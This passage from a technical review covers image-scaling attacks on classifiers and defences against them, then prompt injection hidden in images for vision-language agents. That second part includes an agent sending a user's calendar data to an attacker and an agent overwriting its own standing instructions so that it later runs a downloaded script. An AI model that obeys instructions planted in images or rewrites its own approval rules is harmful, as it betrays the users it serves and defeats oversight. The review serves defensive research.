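| Model alone, 224×224 images | 33% | 45% | 53% | 0.94 |
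| Undefended scaler, ordinary noise | 36% | 50% | 60% | 0.82 |
| Undefended scaler, scaling-aware noise | 74% | 88% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Median filter, ordinary gradient estimate | 19% | 30% | 34% | 2.31 |
| Median filter, improved gradient estimate | 39% | 58% | 67% | 0.68 |

Without a defence, the scaler made the perturbation needed for the attack about 3.4 times smaller, slightly more than the factor of 3 in the calculation. The calculation fits even better in an experiment with the face photographs, where the model had to decide whether a mouth was slightly open. After 20,000 queries, the median perturbation was 3.58 against the model alone, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5. A larger source image therefore helps this attacker too, if the system accepts one.

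The scaler helps only an attacker who takes it into account during the search. Gao and colleagues tried attacking the model first and then hiding the adversarial example with a standard scaling attack. This two-step attack did much worse than the combined search, which did better with 5,000 queries than the two-step attack did with 20,000. HSJ stops just across the decision boundary, and the scaling attack reproduces its target only approximately, so a small error can return the image to the correct class.

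### Moving a median by three levels

The median filter is hard to defeat when the pixel values the attacker wants are far from the medians, as they are when the target is an unrelated photograph. An adversarial perturbation needs values very close to the medians, so the filter is easier to defeat.

Take a window with nine usable pixels, in order of brightness:

150, 170, 185, 195, **200**, 202, 205, 220, 240

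The median is 200. To raise it to 203, the attacker needs five pixels at least that bright. Three already are, so raising the pixels at 202 and 200 to 203 is enough. To lower the median to 0, as in a hidden black picture, the attacker must turn the five darkest pixels black.

| Wanted median | Pixels to change | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 900 | 163,650 |

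With nearest-neighbour scaling and no filter, moving a sampled pixel from 200 to 203 is a squared change of 9, so the filter adds almost nothing to the change the attacker must make in this window. Area scaling over nine pixels would raise the total squared change to 81, because every pixel would have to rise by three.

The filter does better on flat areas. If all nine pixels were 200, the attacker would have to raise five of them by three levels, a total squared change of 45. Adversarial perturbations also often move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which is harder to do when the filter's windows overlap, so the single-window example makes the attack look easier than it is.

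As a side effect, the filter hampers an attacker who has not prepared for it. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with three pixels of values 1, 2 and 3 and a search that raises only the middle one. The first step lifts the median to 3. Further steps enlarge the perturbation but leave the median, and so the model's input, unchanged, and the search stalls. This explains the 34% success rate in the table, well below the rate against the model alone.

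To get round this, they replaced the median with a weighted average when estimating the direction of the search. The average leaves out the darkest and brightest fifths of the window and gives more weight to values near the median, so the search spreads its changes over several pixels. The system under attack still applies the true median. This change raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 67%.

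### What "circumvented" means

Gao and colleagues say that they circumvented four of five scaling defences, namely the median filter and the three detectors from *Decamouflage*. They count a defence as circumvented if the model is still easier to attack with the defended scaler than with no scaler. The median filter therefore counts as circumvented, even though it still stops an attacker who uploads an image of a sheep that scales to an image of a wolf.

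By that standard, the median filter fails, but it removes most of the attacker's advantage. The undefended scaler raised the attack's success rate from 53% to 90%, and the filtered one raised it to 67%. The attacker's advantage in perturbation size fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

The remaining advantage is also uncertain. The study selected 1,000 images, but the published percentages appear to be based on only 95 to 100. For example, the filtered scaler's 39.2%, 57.7% and 67.0% correspond to 38, 56 and 65 images out of 97. With samples of that size, the difference between 53% and 67% is only about twice its standard error, though the comparison would be firmer if both attacks used the same images. Sign-OPT, a second label-only attack, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. It succeeded on 51.6% of images against the model alone and 59.4% through the filtered scaler, compared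 with 86.3% through the unfiltered scaler.

Even a perfect scaling defence would leave this attacker with the 53%, and lowering that figure requires a more robust model.

### The detectors from *Decamouflage*

The down-and-up comparison in *Decamouflage* measures how much an image changes when shrunk and then enlarged again. Gao and colleagues plotted the MSE and SSIM scores for harmless images and for their own attack images, and found the two groups indistinguishable. They report the same for the minimum filter.

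This result is to be expected from the size of the perturbation. At the budget of 1.0 and a ratio of 3, the attacker changes each sampled pixel by about two levels. When the program enlarges the scaled image, these changes add roughly 4 to the MSE, while the alarm threshold is 1,715.

Counting peaks in the image's spectrum did no better. Gao and colleagues' published spectra show extra peaks for a standard scaling attack but none for their own. An adversarial perturbation is much weaker than a hidden photograph, and it raises some pixel values while lowering others, so its changes probably cancel out at the frequencies where peaks would appear.

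Gao and colleagues give no detection rates for the three detectors, only the plots and a few sample spectra. A detector also leaves the scaler unchanged, so an attack image that goes undetected keeps the full advantage it would have without a defence. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on examples might still recognise the perturbation, and that an attacker could respond by adding the detector's output to the quantity that the search optimises, but they tested neither idea.

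### A commercial service

Gao and colleagues also attacked Tencent's image-recognition service, which, according to the 2019 tests by Xiao and colleagues, uses OpenCV's bilinear scaling. They allowed perturbations with a scaled norm of up to 2.0 and counted an attack as successful if the service's score for the original label fell from above 50% to below 10%. The attack used only the labels, not the scores.

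| Queries | Small images | Large images, scaling-aware noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 25.9% |
| 2,000 | 18.2% | 43.1% |
| 3,000 | 21.8% | 51.7% |

The 3,000 queries cost $1.18 per image. The planned sample was 100 images, but the percentages match fractions with denominators of 55 and 58, perhaps because some photographs did not start with a score above 50%. Even so, the difference between 12 successes out of 55 and 30 out of 58 is too large to be due to chance.

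An attacker can avoid most of the queries by computing the perturbation on a substitute model and hoping that it also fools the service. Here too, Gao and colleagues had much more success with large images than with small ones. The substitute model had to be trained to resist adversarial examples, because perturbations computed on an ordinary model did not fool the service.

### Why the random filter resisted

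The random filter was the only defence that Gao and colleagues could not circumvent. To handle its randomness, they calculated the average combined effect of the filter and scaler, which an attacker can do without extra queries. The attacker would then aim the noise at the pixels with the most weight, but on average all pixels have the same weight.

Suppose the filter replaces every pixel with a random pick from the 3×3 window around it, and the scaler then combines nine pixels with weights k₁ to k₉, which add up to 1. A pixel in the middle lies in all nine windows, and each of the nine positions takes on its value with a probability of 1/9. Its expected weight in the output is therefore

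(k₁ + k₂ + … + k₉) / 9 = 1/9

On average, the combination acts like area scaling, whichever scaler comes afterwards and however unevenly its kernel weights the pixels.

The filter as proposed in 2020 differs slightly from this model, because it replaces only the sampled pixels and never copies one sampled pixel into another. In the grey example at β = 4, each window has 60 candidates, and every unsampled pixel lies in four windows. Each of the 15 unsampled pixels in a block therefore contributes 1/60 to each of four output pixels, or 1/15 in total, and the sampled pixels contribute nothing. Because these 15 weights are equal, the smallest perturbation that raises the average output by three levels raises all 15 pixels by three, and it is almost as large as the one needed against area scaling.

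The median filter lacks this property. It also uses the whole window, but only the values near the middle of the ranking affect the result, so an attacker who wants a small change can look for the few pixels that matter.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and every step before it. They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the model's error while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, with 57.9% accuracy on clean images. For the same perturbation size, attacks through the undefended scaler and through the median filter lowered accuracy more than attacks on the model alone, but attacks through the random filter did not.

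On one of their sample images, another white-box attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model with a given confidence, needed a perturbation with a scaled norm of 17.4 against the model alone. It needed 5.8, about a third as much, through the undefended scaler and 14.4 through the median filter.

OpenCV's area scaling and Pillow's bilinear filter passed the same white-box test. Neither uses randomness, so the protection comes from weighting the pixels evenly. Gao and colleagues generalise this by treating a filter and the scaler that follows it as one new scaling function, which must weight all pixels evenly. An owner who can switch to area scaling meets this requirement without adding a filter, and so avoids the grainy images and changed predictions that the random filter causes.

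### The limits of randomised preprocessing

The random filter only has to protect the scaler, so its success is limited evidence that randomness can protect the model itself. In the same year, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues came to a much less favourable view of defences that try to protect the model by applying a random change to each image before the model receives it.

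Earlier researchers had broken many of these defences by averaging the model's response over many random draws at each step of the attack. Gao and colleagues repeated attacks on five of them with one draw per step and more or smaller steps, keeping the other settings the same. The attacks still succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases. An attack that takes hundreds of steps already averages over the randomness, so these defences had too little randomness to stop even a standard attack.

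More randomness causes the model to make more mistakes on harmless images. Owners usually respond by training the model to handle randomly altered images. But if the model learns to give the same answer whatever the random change, it responds to an attack as it would without the defence.

The paper proves this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier goes by the sign of the number, and the attacker can shift the number by a fixed amount. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. With an attacker's shift of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the defence, the paper's formulas give:

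| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Share of these that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random change, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random change, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, majority of many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

When all inputs are counted, the randomised classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. The defence appears to help in the third column, which uses Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness and leaves out the inputs that the defence itself causes the classifier to get wrong. Retraining and voting correct those errors, but they also remove the apparent robustness.

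Experiments with image classifiers showed the same trade-off. One defence chained up to six random transformations. Retraining the classifier brought accuracy on harmless images back above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. Adding random noise to the image also gave less protection once the model had learned to handle the noise.

These findings don't contradict the result for the random filter. Even an attacker who knows the filter's average behaviour exactly finds no pixel with extra weight, so the scaler's protection doesn't depend on the randomness confusing the attacker. The graininess of the filtered images may also make the search harder, at least for an attacker with few queries, and the trade-off should apply to this effect. An owner who retrains the model to recover the predictions lost to the filter would probably lose this added difficulty but keep the scaler's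 protection.

### Is it still a scaling attack?

Quiring and colleagues left the attack out of their 2023 comparison of detectors because they consider it a different threat, one that depends on the model and needs a long iterative search.

The distinction is sound. Unlike a standard scaling attack, this one takes thousands of queries for every new image, and a service could limit or notice them. At Tencent's price, 20,000 queries would cost about $8.

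But the objection doesn't make the median filter any more effective against this attacker. The experiments show that scaling still helps attackers modestly when the filter is in place. The exclusion also means that the 2023 comparison has no figures for this attack against newer detectors, such as those that predict frequency peaks.

The gain from scaling also depends on how the perturbation is measured. Gao and colleagues point out that there is no gain in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker still has to change a sampled pixel by as much as before, and gains only by leaving the neighbouring pixels unchanged.

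### Later attacks on whole pipelines

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) extended the idea from scaling to cropping, compression and other routine steps. They started from their own finding that ordinary label-only attacks become up to seven times less effective when a preprocessing step precedes the model. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that ordinary noise worked about as well through a scaler as against the model alone.

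For scaling, the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. Sitawarin and colleagues measure the perturbation in the large image without dividing by the scaling ratio. The average perturbation found by HSJ rose from 3.6 to 16.5 when a system shrank images from 1024×1024 to 224×224 with nearest-neighbour scaling. Dividing 16.5 by the scaling ratio, about 4.6, gives 3.6 again. The scaled norm used by Gao and colleagues is closer to what PSNR measures, since the same total change is less visible when spread over a larger picture.

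Their own attack on scaling is simpler than scaling-aware noise. The attacker shrinks the photograph first and submits images that already have the model's input size, so that the scaler leaves them unchanged. Any existing label-only attack can then work on the model directly. Once it has found a small adversarial image, the attacker calculates the large image from it with one formula:

large attack image = original + M⁺ · (small attack image − scaled original)

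Here M is the matrix that describes the scaler, and its pseudo-inverse M⁺ gives the smallest change to the large image that produces the wanted change in the small one. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, such attacks do as well by their measure against a complete system as against the model alone. By the scaled norm, the same result would again be a gain by a factor of the scaling ratio.

This is a two-step attack, like the one that did badly in the earlier study. It probably does better because the formula reproduces the small image exactly, so the result doesn't cross back over the decision boundary. The formula relies on scaling being linear, so it wouldn't work on a median filter, which is nonlinear.

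Sitawarin and colleagues also showed how to identify the preprocessing, often with a few hundred queries. Label-only attacks are also still improving. A more recent paper, *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks*, shows that the usual probing with small steps gives reliable directions only for a few important pixels and leaves unnecessary changes in the rest. Since scaling-aware noise is an add-on to such attacks, a better search could make it stronger too.

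*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine preprocessing, particularly compression, can greatly weaken adversarial examples. A service that recompresses uploads before scaling them would disturb changes of two brightness levels, but an attacker who queries that service receives labels that already reflect the compression. Sitawarin and colleagues designed a second attack for preprocessing steps that can't be undone exactly, such as compression. It favours changes that survive the preprocessing, much as scaling-aware noise favours pixels that survive scaling.

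## Defending vision-language models against hidden instructions

Vision-language models read the words in a picture and sometimes follow them as if the user had typed them. An attacker can therefore manipulate a model by hiding text in an image, without causing a misclassification. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as a web page, an email or an image. A scaling attack makes the injection harder to notice because the words become readable only in the smaller copy that the model receives.

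### What changes when the target is text

When an attacker fools an image classifier, the immediate result is a wrong label. A vision-language model often runs as an agent, a program that can use tools to read a calendar, send an email or run commands. The damage from an attack then depends on which tools the agent can use and whether anyone has to approve their use.

Hidden text also differs from a hidden photograph because it may cover only part of the scaled image and needs just enough contrast to be legible. This makes it more like a small trigger or a faint blend, both of which most of the older detectors missed, than like an attack that replaces the whole image. The attacker does face one new constraint, because the letters must stay readable after scaling, and a small output size leaves room for only a few words.

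### Attacks on commercial products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on six products. Five were Google's: the command-line program Gemini CLI, the developer platform Vertex AI, Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The sixth was Genspark, an AI agent service. Trail of Bits notes that newer models rarely require a fixed image size, but that the software around them may still shrink large images.

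In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploads a harmless-looking picture. The hidden text makes the agent use Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI shows no preview and asks for no confirmation. Vertex AI Studio displays the picture, but at full size, so the user sees something different from what the model receives.

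Trail of Bits sent each product test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examined the distortions to find out how the product scaled images. The company also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that makes attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Trail of Bits published no success rates, so its demonstrations prove that the attack is possible but not how often it works. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk, extends the concern to audio processing and dithering.

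Trail of Bits reports no response from either company. According to a short news summary, *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security vulnerability in its default configuration, because users have to override default safety settings for the attack to succeed. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which approves every tool call automatically. Both statements can be true if Gemini CLI normally asks for approval and the Zapier configuration turns this off. Google's answer, as summarised, addresses what the agent is allowed to do but not the difference between the image the user sees and the one the model receives.

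### Chameleon

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried to automate the search for a working attack image. Their program adds small random changes to a large photograph, submits it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and adjusts the changes according to the response, with a penalty for visible distortion. They compared two search methods on 20 images; one succeeded in 87 of 100 trials and the other in 91.

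These figures are weak evidence for a scaling attack. The published search procedure does not target the sampled pixels, and Zeeshan and Satti report no control test with unscaled images. Success rates were similar for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling (86% to 92%), although an attack on sampled pixels normally depends on the algorithm. The search also used an average of only 12 to 16 queries per trial, which is very little feedback for arranging legible text among the 57 million colour values of a 4368×4368 image. The noise may simply have disturbed the model's answers, since Zeeshan and Satti also count unintended classifications and responses as manipulated decisions.

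The paper's reporting also has problems. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for static attacks, but the body contains no results for static attacks. The paper lists more search steps than queries, although each step requires a query. The changes to the images are also larger than the word "imperceptible" suggests. The average distortions correspond to a PSNR of about 21 dB for one method and 23 dB for the other, both below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues regarded as a strong match.

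As defences, Zeeshan and Satti suggest consistency checks across scales and training on scaled images. They tested neither.

### Text that survives averaging

In a more careful experiment, Zhao and colleagues used generated scenes in which a dense texture, such as woven fabric or foliage, obscures the instruction at 512×512 pixels. At 64×64, the texture blurs away and the words remain.

They fixed a set of 300 images before showing them to four commercial models, and asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. An attack succeeded if the model missed the instruction at full size but reported it in the scaled copy:

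| Model | Scaled to 64×64 | Scaled to 128×128 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.8% | 17.7% |

The average fell to 6.9% at 224×224 and 5.6% at 336×336. Zhao and colleagues describe 64×64 as a stress test and don't claim that commercial products shrink images that far. They also don't claim that people would miss the words, because they compared only the models' answers at different sizes.

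In a second experiment, agents reported hidden instructions much more often than they acted on them. The images appeared on a web page that the agents had to use. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of cases and took an action that served the attacker in 4.0% (12 of 300). For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.3% and 3.7% (11 of 300). The task had told both agents to look for hidden text, which probably raised the reporting rates. The study's baseline led to 7 and 5 such actions, so the difference could easily be chance.

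Zhao and colleagues then tried several kinds of preprocessing on another 100 images, with the open model Qwen2.5-VL as the victim:

| Preprocessing | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Area scaling | 67% |
| Median filter, 3×3 pixels | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area scaling | 69% |
| Gaussian blur | 67% |
| Random masking, repeated five times | 68% |

Area scaling, the best-supported defence against planted pixels, made no difference here. It works by averaging the sampled pixels with their neighbours, but in these images the block averages themselves form the words. The inequality that limits attacks on area scaling doesn't help either, because an attacker who generates the whole picture doesn't have to keep it close to a source image.

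Trail of Bits argues that looking for the least vulnerable scaling algorithm is not a robust approach, whereas Quiring and colleagues and Gao and colleagues recommend robust algorithms. For planted pixels, the experiments support using robust algorithms, and Trail of Bits presents no tests to the contrary. But no choice of algorithm would stop an image whose broad areas of light and dark already spell out the instruction.

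### Preprocessing and other prompt injections

Two other studies from 2026 tested preprocessing against prompt injection, though neither used a scaling attack. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) printed a visible line of text at the top of document images and refined the wording through repeated queries until the model made a tool call of the attacker's choosing. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed pixel values, with an average limit of 16 levels, rather than adding text. This made the model perform a different task from the one the user had asked for.

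Chen and colleagues measured how often the tool call still succeeded after each defence:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Shrinking to half size and enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

In the last row, a separate model first extracts the text from the image. The victim model then receives the image and the extracted text, with a warning before and after the text.

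Chen and colleagues optimised their images against the undefended models and did not adapt the attack to any of these defences, so an attacker who prepared for them would probably do better. Shrinking and enlarging the image seems to work by blurring the letters. The attack on GPT-5.5 depended heavily on letter size, succeeding in 5% of cases with 8-pixel letters and 47% at the default size, so an attacker who expected the blurring could try larger letters.

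Yang and colleagues tested two defences, random resizing with padding and JPEG compression. Without a defence, perturbations computed on one model redirected four other models in 90% to 96% of cases on one set of photographs. Random resizing cut this to between 5% and 25%, and JPEG compression to between 6% and 11%. On two other sets, 13% to 39% of the attacks still worked after random resizing. Yang and colleagues had computed the perturbations to withstand moderate scaling, rotation and blur, and did not compute new ones against each defence.

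A third type of defence, which combines the model's answers to several randomly masked copies, kept the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack below 10% throughout. Random masking had no effect on Zhao and colleagues' images, probably because a perturbation depends on many precise pixel values acting together, while letters formed from broad patches remain readable when parts are missing. A defence's performance against one kind of injection is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against another.

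Random resizing should in principle disrupt planted text, because an attacker has to know the output size to target the sampled pixels. Neither study tested this.

### Safeguards in the product

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to avoid scaling and limit the size of uploads. If the model receives exactly the pixels that the user sees, the attacker has no scaling step to exploit. This follows from how the attack works, but nobody has published a test. It also assumes that no later step shrinks the image, which developers using another company's model may be unable to check. A limit that reduces scaling without eliminating it may still help, since the success rate in the Zhao experiment fell from 58.8% at a ratio of 8 to 5.6% at a ratio of about 1.5. However, the attackers had made those images for the larger ratio, and images made for a smaller one might succeed more often.

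Where scaling is unavoidable, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the image that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. A preview would make a hidden paragraph legible, but it only helps if someone looks at it before the model acts, and nobody does when an agent browses the web unattended. No study has tested previews against scaling attacks.

Some injections would also be hard to see in a preview. Chen and colleagues lowered the contrast of their printed line until its background nearly matched the page. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 no longer obeyed it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still obeyed it in 77% of cases. A perturbation like Yang and colleagues' contains no words for the user to notice.

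Smoothing before scaling relies on the hidden text lying in the sampled pixels. This is true of Trail of Bits' attacks, but nobody has published a test of smoothing against them. In the grey example, area scaling turns black letters hidden for nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 4 into letters with a value of 187.5 on a background of 200. Such a faint remnant would seldom make a classifier output the attacker's class, but a model that can read nearly invisible text might still make out the words. A median filter would be the better choice because it leaves no remnant in this example.

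ScaleGuard is the only consistency check across scales with published tests against hidden text, and it reduced the attack's success without stopping it. Its small copies measure 256, 128 and 64 pixels. Text planted for nearest-neighbour scaling to 224 pixels might leave at most a faint remnant in them. To catch planted text, a system would have to include a copy made with its own scaling algorithm and output size.

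Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive tool call unless the user explicitly confirms it. This safeguard is meant to work even when an injection gets through, however the attacker hid the text. It depends on users reading each request before approving it. The Gemini CLI demonstration ran with confirmation turned off, and nobody has reported repeating it with confirmation on.

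The agent must also be unable to change the rules for confirmation. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the danger with OpenClaw, an agent they connected to a chat channel. An image and an accompanying message made the agent overwrite a file of its own standing instructions. The new instructions approved certain actions in advance, so the attacker could then get the agent to download and run a script. In simulation, this kind of attack succeeded in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and in every case with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ordinary program code should therefore enforce the confirmation, and its settings should be stored where the agent cannot change them. Confirmation still does not protect against harm in the answer itself, such as a false summary of a document.

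### Filters, detectors and measures built for photographs

No one appears to have published a test of the selective median filter, the selective random filter or the 2023 detectors on hidden text. The Zhao experiment used an ordinary median filter, which processes every pixel. The selective filters could not have run there, because Lanczos scaling at a ratio of 8 reads every pixel and leaves no unsampled ones to copy from.

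Both filters should work against planted text much as they do against a planted photograph, since they repair each window separately. They could do much more damage to harmless images, though, because people also give vision-language models screenshots and scanned pages. On photographs, the median filter preserved about 99% of a classifier's predictions. But a straight black stroke on white paper has to fill more than half of the filter's window for the median to be black, so the filter erases strokes narrower than about β pixels, which would be less than one pixel wide after scaling. Area scaling would keep these strokes as grey lines, which a model might still be able to read.

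The predicted frequency peaks should also appear when the attacker plants text on the sampling grid, but they would be weaker if the text covered only a small area. The images used by Zhao and colleagues have no such grid. The 2023 thresholds come from ImageNet photographs, so documents with sharp edges and regular lines of type could produce a different rate of false alarms.

The top-five test from 2020 doesn't carry over to hidden text, because it compares only a classifier's labels. A classifier might give a page the same label whether its text is legible or garbled, so the test could count an attack as successful even when the model can't read the instruction. It could also count an attack as failed when a photograph keeps its label but a legible command remains in one corner. The finding that attackers must rewrite about 40% of each window to defeat the median filter relies on this test,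 so the threshold for text could be higher or lower.

PSNR is no better at measuring whether a person would notice the text. Black letters that cover 1% of a white page produce a mean squared error of about 650 and a PSNR of 20 dB. The same letters in a grey only 50 levels darker than the page give about 34 dB, well above the threshold for a strong match, even though anyone could read them.

A test on hidden text has to establish whether the model reads the instruction, whether it acts on it and whether it still answers the user's question correctly. Even the result for reading depends on the scoring rule. On the 70 images used to test ScaleGuard, the undefended attack succeeded 61.4% of the time under the looser rule and 15.7% under a stricter one that required an exact match. ScaleGuard lowered the exact-match rate to 5.7%. In the test with an adaptive attacker, only seven attacks succeeded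 under the exact-match rule without the defence, too few to show whether the detector still helped.
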